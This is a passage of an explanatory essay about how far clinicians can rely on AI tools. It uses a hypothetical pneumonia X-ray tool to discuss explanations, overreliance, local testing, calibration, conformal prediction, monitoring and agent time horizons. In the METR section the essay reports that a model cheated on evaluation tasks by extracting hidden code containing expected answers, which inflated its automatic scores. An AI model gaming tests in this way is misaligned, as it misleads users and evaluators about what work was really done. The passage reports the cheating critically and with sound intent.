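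A clinic that tested the explanations while the tool was working well, and measured only accuracy, would conclude that they helped. But they might stop helping if the tool began to make more errors, for example after the clinic replaced its X-ray machine. Even when the tool is right in 95% of cases, the explanations change the kinds of error doctors make. In 1,000 patients, doctors who saw explanations would reject about 28 right answers instead of 76, but they would accept 35 wrong ones instead of 20. If those 15 additional errors were dangerous misses, the explanations would do more harm than good.

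Agreement with the tool also doesn't prove that it influenced anybody. The clinic's doctors are right in 88% of cases on their own. If their errors are independent of the tool's, they would agree with 88% of its right answers and 12% of its wrong ones without seeing them. The doctors accept 40% of the tool's wrong answers, but 12 of those 40 percentage points would have been errors anyway. Researchers can separate influence from coincidental agreement by asking for an answer before they show the advice, or by comparing with a group that gets no advice.

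### The average effect of an explanation

The best recent summary is Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It combines 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on tasks where each decision was either right or wrong. Haag left out experiments that put the same people through several conditions, because of the practice problem.

To compare experiments on different tasks, Haag divided each difference in average accuracy by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's accuracy varied. People given explained advice were more accurate than people given no advice by 0.52 standard deviations (roughly 4,600 participants), but more accurate than people given unexplained advice by only 0.09 (roughly 7,700 participants). If doctors' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gains would be about 5 points and 1 point.

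Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which is higher if, for instance, the researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups. The gain from adding explanations to the advice was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The 0.05 could easily be due to chance. When he excluded only the high-risk experiments, the average was 0.07, and its margin of error included zero.

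So most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. But explanations may affect people more than this suggests, because Haag measured accuracy over right and wrong advice together. If the tool were right in 86% of cases, the explanations at the invented clinic would score zero on this measure, even though they halved the number of errors the doctors caught.

Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, are slightly more hopeful that the choice of method matters. They reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged or used explanations of medical images. In several of these, explanations based on similar examples or named concepts were associated with better decisions, whereas heat maps and other attributions were mostly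 associated with more favourable opinions of the system. But they call this evidence fragile, and many of the studies did not measure decisions.

Their review includes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons that follows the three-condition design. The surgeons were right in 82.5% of cases when working alone, 87.7% when they saw the system's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and it is about the size one would expect from Haag's average.

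### Large differences between people

An average can also hide people who react in opposite ways. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from an ultrasound image. The study's network compared parts of an image with stored examples, a design that Rudin recommends for vision. The clinicians saw those examples, with heat maps, as explanations of its estimates.

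Each clinician estimated ages for 65 images alone, then with the network's estimate, then with the explanation as well.

| Average over ten clinicians | Alone | With the estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the network | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
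| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The weight of advice is a measure for tasks where the answer is a number:

$$\frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{system's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a clinician first estimates 200 days, sees the network's prediction of 220 and settles on 213, the advice has a weight of 0.65. The weight is 0 if the advice changed nothing and 1 if the clinician adopted it.

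Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician relied on the network when its estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's initial one, or did not rely on it when its estimate was further away. The measure covers only whether the clinician was right to move towards the network's estimate on that image, so the final estimate could still be poor.

The network's estimates clearly reduced the clinicians' error. The explanations made no significant difference to anything in the table except confidence, which rose slightly. With ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the explanations. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

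Individual clinicians responded very differently to the explanations. One clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time, both with and without explanations. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. One clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

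Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but none of the traits Nicolson and colleagues had recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. A clinic with six doctors could therefore not assume that its own staff would respond as the average clinician did.

On its own, the network had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates. At the last stage, they wrongly failed to rely on it more than twice as often as they wrongly relied on it. That may be particular to this task, because sonographers do not normally estimate age by looking at an image and so had little basis for judging when the network was wrong.

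### Explanations that show the fault

A heat map that highlights the scanner mark ought to warn a doctor to ignore the tool's answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a similar situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states written patient cases and a model's predictions. Some clinicians also saw explanations, which marked the areas of the image the model had used.

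With a normal model and its explanations, the clinicians' diagnoses were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without help. With models that the researchers had deliberately biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up for the loss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

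This weakens the case for relying on doctors to catch shortcuts case by case. The explanations contained the information an auditor would want, and someone looking for faults in the model might well have found them, but the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. If the clinic's vendor discovers that its tool uses the scanner mark, it should repair or withdraw the tool, because showing a heat map on each image is a poor substitute.

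### Written reasons from a language model

Written reasons might be easier to judge than coloured patches. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 patients in their own words, using a short description and one or two scans of each patient. The first group worked without a model. GPT-4 gave the second group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the fourth a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

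Accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with the plain diagnosis than in the group that had no help, and 2.5 points higher with the list, but neither difference was significant. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points higher than with no help, a clear improvement, and 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's mistakes.

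The two rates give only partial support to this conclusion. GPT-4 produced a new answer for each format, so the groups did not receive equally good advice. (The table gives a range where acceptance differed according to whether the reasons were correct. For the list, it counts only the diagnosis at the top.)

| What the radiologists saw | Model's diagnosis right | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
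|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who read the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the plain diagnosis. They accepted right ones somewhat more often, and more of the diagnoses they saw were right. That could explain a good part of their lead. In a statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the advice, the reasoning still came out ahead. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom all three formats had been right or all three had been wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. (This comparison drops the patients for whom the format mattered most to the advice, so it may be too strict.)

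The radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses usually followed the model's first choice when it was wrong, even though a list looks like the more cautious format. Doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete, so people stop looking for others.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

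Even a doctor who can't tell whether one answer is wrong might notice over time that a tool is often wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice this with language models. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an adviser. For the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

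In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the last question, 95% sided with an adviser that had always been right and 61% with one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, nobody told participants the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. When asked afterwards, these participants did rate the bad adviser as wrong more often, so they had some sense that it was unreliable even though they followed it.

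These participants had been unsure of their answers to the last question. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had a conversation with the adviser. The rest saw only a line saying which answer was correct, with no reasons.

| Students who switched to the wrong answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
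|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% switched after a conversation and 17% after a bare answer, so the adviser's reasons more than doubled overreliance, even among people who had been right and were on average 95% sure of it. The top left figure is the most relevant to a good tool. Students who had seen the adviser get four questions in a row right were the easiest to mislead on the fifth.

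The results from earlier questions in the same experiment were more favourable. When students had no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, they accepted 25% of right bare answers and 32% of wrong ones, so they could not tell them apart. After a conversation, they accepted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. Reasons therefore increased acceptance of right advice much more than acceptance of wrong advice. If half of the advice had been right, the students' accuracy in these disagreements would have risen from 46.5% with bare answers to 66.5% after a conversation. However, Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it concerns questions on which the students felt confident. On the questions that participants in the first two experiments knew least about, true and false arguments were equally persuasive.

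The models in these experiments were told to be as persuasive as possible and were allowed to lie, and the participants were mostly psychology students answering puzzles. A clinical tool would not normally argue this way, so the percentages don't apply to clinics, though doctors probably need feedback too. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what the diagnosis turned out to be, so using a tool may make the doctor familiar with it but teach them little about when to rely on it. A clinic can provide feedback by following up some patients and telling the doctors which of the tool's answers were wrong.

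### Explanations that make checking cheap

The strongest case for explanations comes from work on why people accept wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people skip checking an answer when the effort seems greater than the likely gain.

In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do unaided, because reading the explanation was then easier than working out the answer. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when participants could earn a larger bonus for correct answers. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly a choice, which means a designer can change it.

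The time it takes to check an answer matters a lot. In a hypothetical example, if the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a doctor who checks every answer finds one error per 20 checks on average. If each check means rereading the whole X-ray for three minutes, finding that error takes an hour. If the explanation allows a reliable check in 15 seconds, finding it takes five minutes, and a busy doctor might check every answer.

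Heat maps on X-rays seldom make an AI's answer easier to check. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung still has to read the X-ray to know whether it shows pneumonia. When a language model quotes the line of a patient's notes on which it based a recommendation, the doctor can check that fact much more easily. The average effect of explanations may be so small partly because the average includes many that save no work.

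Citing sources has a similar purpose. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a system that labelled claims true or false. Participants could use its verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither.

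Overall, participants used 73% of the system's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Explanations did not change these rates significantly. The rates were 76% and 39% with explanations of the verdict, 71% and 32% with explanations of uncertainty, and 73% and 36% with neither. The system's stated certainty had a clearer effect, as participants used 63% of the verdicts given with high certainty and 47% of those given with low certainty.

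Participants said they used the documents most, and almost everyone opened at least one. Warren and colleagues think this access kept overreliance down, which is plausible, but the experiment can't show it because every group had documents. The experiment does show that explanations can displace checking. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations.

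Where the sources are placed seems to matter too. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a system linked to outside pages, and people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. In one of these experiments, people still overrelied less on answers that came with sources. Because few people read the sources, Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' reputation explains much of this difference. People could trust a wrong answer for the same reason if it linked to a reputable source.

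### Asking people to think first

An interface can also make people commit to an answer before they see the system's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. A related proposal is for the system to give evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Both are meant to stop people from adopting the advice without thinking about the case.

A person who has already decided may also be slower to accept good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software made doctors more accurate if it offered suggestions before they had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if it did so afterwards. So thinking first may reduce overreliance partly by making people rely less on all advice, good or bad.

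Suppose that the clinic's doctors record their own reading first, and then accept 85% of the tool's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Compared with seeing the unexplained answer straight away, recording their own reading first lowers their accuracy from 90.4% to 84.8% if the tool is right in 95% of cases, but raises it from 79.2% to 83.0% if the tool is right in only 60%.

### A trial at the clinic

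The clinic could test its own doctors on old X-rays with known diagnoses. If it picked 100 at random, the tool would be wrong on only about five, far too few to measure how often the doctors catch its errors. It could instead ask the developer for the 100 images the tool got wrong in its test and mix them with 100 it got right. Half the doctors would see the tool's answers with explanations and half without.

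The doctors' accuracy in this trial would mean little, because half of the advice would be wrong. The two rates are more useful, since the clinic can put them into the formula with a realistic share of right answers. They will not exactly match the rates in ordinary use, because doctors who notice that the tool is wrong half the time will grow suspicious of it. To limit this, the clinic should not reveal the correct diagnoses until the trial is over. If only a few doctors take part, one or two unusual ones could also determine the result.

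The formula also requires the share of cases at this clinic in which the tool is right. If the explanations have the effects assumed earlier, the clinic should show them when that share is above 86% and hide them when it is below. The clinic cannot find out which is the case from any experiment on the doctors.

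## Measuring reliability without an explanation

The clinic can find out how often the tool is right by testing it on its own patients' X-rays, even without an explanation of how the tool works.

### Testing on local cases

The clinic should use consecutive patients, because selecting clear images would overstate the tool's accuracy. Doctors should make each diagnosis without seeing the tool's answer, and use later test results where they exist.

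Suppose the tool is right on 180 of 200 local images. The best estimate of its accuracy is 90%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 85% to 93%. In the earlier example, explanations helped the doctors only if the tool was right in more than 86% of cases, so 200 images aren't quite enough to decide whether to show the explanations. If the tool is right on 720 of 800 images, the range narrows to 88–92%, which is enough to decide because all of it is above 86%.

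A vendor's general score is a poor substitute for a local test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six language models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

The doctors also need to hear the result in a form they can use. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a system that was right 80% of the time. Some first practised on eight reviews, half of which the system got wrong. The practice was meant to teach them when to rely on the system, but they underestimated it and relied on it less, and became no better at choosing when to rely on it. So a clinic that shows its doctors examples of the tool's mistakes should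 also tell them how rare those mistakes are.

### How much a clean record proves

A dangerous miss may be too rare to appear in 200 images, or even in 2,000. If a failure has probability $p$ in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

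The developer found no dangerous misses in 2,000 images, so the true rate could be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the clinic takes 10,000 X-rays a year, there could be up to 15 dangerous misses among them.

Even this limit may be too optimistic, because only patients with serious pneumonia can suffer a dangerous miss. If 200 of the test images showed serious pneumonia, the limit for those patients is 3/200, or 1.5%.

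Showing that the rate of dangerous misses is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 images without one, which would be 30 years of the clinic's work. If one miss occurs, the upper limit on the rate becomes about 4.7/$n$ for $n$ images, and the clinic needs roughly 474,000 images in total to make the same claim.

All this assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. In the scanner example, the mark could have appeared on every scan showing serious pneumonia in the developer's test, but on only half of such scans at the clinic. If 4% of the clinic's patients have serious pneumonia, a tool that relies only on the mark would miss it in 2% of all patients, about 13 times the supposed upper limit.

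The tool must also stay the same, so the cautious course is to start counting again whenever the developer retrains it.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The number of test cases needed is impractically large for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software such as flight controls, with a required failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

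Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. In one, engineers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. For one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curve implied that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

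Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Two X-ray networks trained on the same hospitals' images could also fail together, because both could learn the scanner mark.

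The argument leaves two options: lowering the requirement to a level that tests can demonstrate, or no longer claiming that tests show it has been met. Other specialists broadly agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

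For hand-written software, engineers can add other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Such a proof is much harder for a network that reads X-rays. Its developers trained it on examples because nobody could specify exactly what pneumonia looks like.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. The X-ray tool is such a system, and at that speed it could process 300,000 images in about eight hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. At three minutes an image, a radiologist would need 15,000 hours to check them all.

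### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are well suited to measurement, because thousands of them run at once and serious crashes usually come to light. Matching American drivers is also a much less demanding standard than the one for flight controls. They have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or roughly 4 per 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour. Butler and Finelli would class this as moderate reliability, which is just within the range that testing can measure.

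Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper 95% confidence limit on its death rate would have been 3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. A fleet needs about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and more if any deaths occur.

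Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the record provides more evidence about them. A 2025 comparison by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is good evidence about ordinary crashes, though it comes from the company. It is weaker evidence about how the cars would perform in a city with snow or with new software. The public was also sharing the road with the cars while Waymo collected most of this evidence.

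### Calibration

The measurements so far describe the tool's overall reliability, but a doctor has to decide whether to rely on it for a particular patient. The tool's probabilities could help if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

To check this, the clinic sorts the answers into groups by confidence and calculates

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\bigr|$$

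where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that were right and $\bar{c}_b$ is the average confidence. Suppose that in 1,000 local cases, the tool gives 800 answers with an average confidence of 99% and gets 98% of them right. It gives the other 200 with an average confidence of 75% and gets 83% right. The calibration error is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 8 = 2.4$ percentage points.

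Calibration alone doesn't identify doubtful cases. A tool that reports 95% confidence in every answer, and is right 95% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor tell which answers are wrong. To do that, the tool must also discriminate, giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination in 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using software tools to complete tasks, and rated their own confidence when they finished. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. A recent model's confidence ratings may therefore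 match its overall success rate without distinguishing its successes from its failures.

Errors in the answer key can also distort measurements of reliability. Nearly half of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test contained errors, so Rabanser and colleagues used only 26. The models looked better calibrated on those 26, because a model that is confident and right appears overconfident if the key is wrong.

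A change in how common the disease is will worsen calibration, but the clinic can correct for it. Suppose half of the developer's patients had pneumonia and 10% of the clinic's do. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The clinic multiplies these by 1/9, the odds of pneumonia among its own patients, and gets about 2.1 to 1, or 68%. This works only if pneumonia and healthy lungs look the same in both places. The correction would not fix the confidence scores of a tool that had learned the scanner mark.

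### Letting the tool abstain

Once the confidence scores help predict which answers are right, the clinic can ignore the tool's less confident answers and leave those cases to its doctors. In the example above, the tool makes 16 errors in its 800 confident answers and 34 in the other 200. Following all 1,000 answers would produce 50 errors.

If the doctors are right on 88% of the 200 images, as they usually are, they make 24 errors and the total falls to 40. But images that are hard for the tool are probably hard for people as well. If the doctors are right on only 80% of them, they make 40 errors and the total rises to 56. So before the clinic sets a cut-off, it has to measure how accurate its doctors are on the cases the tool would pass to them, rather than use their average for all patients.

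Abstention fails under distribution shift when the tool is confidently wrong. A tool that had learned to read only the mark might be equally confident about every image. It would then be wrong about half the images at the clinic and never abstain.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any model, even one whose probabilities aren't calibrated.

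The clinic starts with, say, 99 of its own images whose diagnoses it knows. For each, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the tool gave to the correct diagnosis. A low score means that the tool did well. With an error target of 10%, the cut-off $q$ is the score in position

$$\lceil (99 + 1) \times (1 - 0.10) \rceil = 90$$

when the scores run from smallest to largest. For a new patient, the clinic keeps every diagnosis whose score would be at most $q$.

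Suppose the tool is right on 85 of the 99 images and the 90th smallest score is 0.70. The clinic then keeps any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. If the tool assigns pneumonia a probability of 0.95, the set contains only "pneumonia". If it assigns 0.55, the set contains both diagnoses, and the doctor knows the tool's output doesn't rule out either one.

The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, because the new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the right diagnosis.

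That 90% is an average over all patients, so if 10% of them have pneumonia, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of healthy patients and only 45% of sick ones. The clinic can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each group from 99 images of that group. The 90% is also an average over possible samples of 99 images. With any one sample, the true figure usually lies between about 84% and 95%.

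The method also needs many images to meet a very low error target. With 99 images, the smallest useful target is 1%, and below that the set of predicted diagnoses has to include every possible diagnosis. A target of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 images.

The advertised error rate is reliable only if new patients come from the same source as the images used to set the cut-off. Suppose a tool looks only at the mark and always gives its answer a probability of 0.95. If the clinic set the cut-off using 99 of the developer's images, about five would have a score of 0.95 and the rest 0.05, so the cut-off would almost certainly be 0.05. Each patient would then get a single diagnosis, and the error rate would be 50% instead of the advertised 10%.

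If the clinic used 99 of its own images, about half would have a score of 0.95, and the cut-off would also be 0.95. Every set would then contain both diagnoses, so the clinic would know that the tool was useless.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can also flag cases the tool may not have been prepared for. One common method records the numbers the network computes internally for each training image, then measures how far the new image's numbers are from the nearest set. The clinic picks a distance, usually one that few ordinary images exceed, beyond which a doctor reads the image without the tool.

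False alarms are a problem because unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose a tool trained only on adults is used on 1,000 patients, 10 of whom are children. A detector that flags 8 of the children and 5% of the adults produces about 58 alarms, of which about 50 are false. That may still be acceptable if a second reading takes three minutes.

A detector of this kind measures distance in the network's internal representation, so it can miss a change that the network ignores. It also judges each image separately, which makes it almost useless against the scanner mark. Pneumonia images without the mark made up 5% of the pneumonia cases in the training data, but they make up half at the clinic. Each one still resembles images from training, so the detector cannot detect that they have become more common.

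Comparing whole batches of images would not necessarily help. The mark appears on half of the developer's 2,000 images and half of the clinic's, so a program that counted marks would find no difference. The link between the mark and the disease has changed, and only images with known diagnoses can show that.

### Monitoring after deployment

Patients, machines and software change, so the clinic has to keep measuring after it starts to use the tool. The easiest things to track, because they require no diagnoses, are image quality, how often the tool reports pneumonia, and how often doctors disagree with it. If the tool suddenly reports pneumonia in half of all patients when doctors expect one in ten, it needs attention whatever the cause. However, an outbreak of pneumonia could also raise the rate, and doctors who have become used to the tool may stop disagreeing with it.

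Measuring the tool's accuracy requires knowing what each patient had. The clinic may never learn what was wrong with a patient it sent home, so it finds false alarms more easily than misses. It can get a better record by choosing 50 patients at random each month, including those on whom the tool and the doctor agreed, and having a radiologist read their images without seeing the tool's answer.

If the tool is still right 95% of the time, it will make six or more errors in about 4% of samples of 50. If its accuracy has fallen to 85%, it will do so in 78% of them. An alarm set at six errors would therefore probably catch a fall of this size within a month or two, and would give a false alarm about every two years. A new failure that affects one patient in a thousand would usually go unnoticed for well over a year.

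Monitoring is the only one of these methods that does not depend on the future resembling the past, but it reveals a failure only after patients have received the wrong answer. The clinic can reduce the harm by repeating its local test whenever it knows something has changed, such as the X-ray machine or the version of the tool.

### Time horizons for language models and agents

An X-ray tool does one job, whereas an agent may spend minutes or days on very different tasks. METR rates agents by the length of task they can complete. To measure length, it pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Each model tries every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people took, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task lengths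 at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

A model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Few people would rely on a system that fails one time in five. If a system's success rate follows a curve that passes through 50% for 16-hour tasks and 80% for 4-hour tasks, and the same curve holds for shorter tasks, the success rate reaches 99% at about ten minutes and 99.9% at one minute. The 99% and 99.9% figures are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish such figures. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

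The horizon is also an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, had mixed results on another third, and always failed on the rest, where trying again would not help.

Even the 50% figures have become uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few tasks were left that could set an upper bound.

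In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). For instance, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
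| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The first row matters most to someone who wants the work done properly, but the table also shows how badly an automatic score can mislead a user who never looks at how the agent obtained it.

Success on METR's tasks is a doubtful guide to success on other work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes, all of which METR acknowledges. The first detailed figures from inside AI companies partly support him. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than the horizons he extrapolates from a general index of capability. Part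 of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the real horizons three or four times shorter than the extrapolated ones.

The kind of work matters as much as its length. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents an updated set of METR measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new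 evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

### Consistency across repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task today and fail at the same task tomorrow. An agent that averages an 80% success rate on 100 tasks could always complete the same 80 and never the other 20, or it could have an 80% chance of completing each task on every attempt. The first kind is much easier to work with, because a user can learn which tasks to give it.

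To distinguish them, researchers repeat each task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs, averaged over tasks. For five runs, the first agent scores 80% and the second scores $0.8^5$, or 33%. Rabanser and colleagues use a measure of consistency that ignores whether the agent is any good:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

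Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at every task. The second agent above scores 0.36.

The researchers ran each task five times and found low consistency in all 15 models, even though they turned the setting that adds randomness to zero where they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models mostly coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and confidence, rose moderately over two years on the customer-service tasks and barely rose on the others. These results come from only two collections of tasks, and a different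 setup around the same models might change them.

The clinic could run its language model five times on each patient's notes and pass the case to a doctor whenever the recommendations differ. This would catch unstable answers but not a mistake that the model makes every time. The X-ray tool always gives the same answer for the same image, and that answer can still be wrong. Repeated runs also don't count as new patients, because all five runs on one patient may succeed or fail for the same reason. If five runs on each of 400 patients produce no dangerous recommendations, the rate of dangerous recommendations among future patients could still be as high as 3/400.

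*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable result for each measure before the runs begin, and not combining the measures into one score. The clinic might require the same recommendation in all five runs for at least 95% of patients, and no dangerous recommendation in any run. If it set these limits after seeing the results, it would be tempted to choose ones the model had already met.

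## Deciding how much to rely on the system

The clinic can now estimate how often the tool is right about the clinic's patients, but still cannot explain why. People disagree about whether this estimate is enough to act on, and the answer affects what evidence the clinic needs before it stops checking the tool.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

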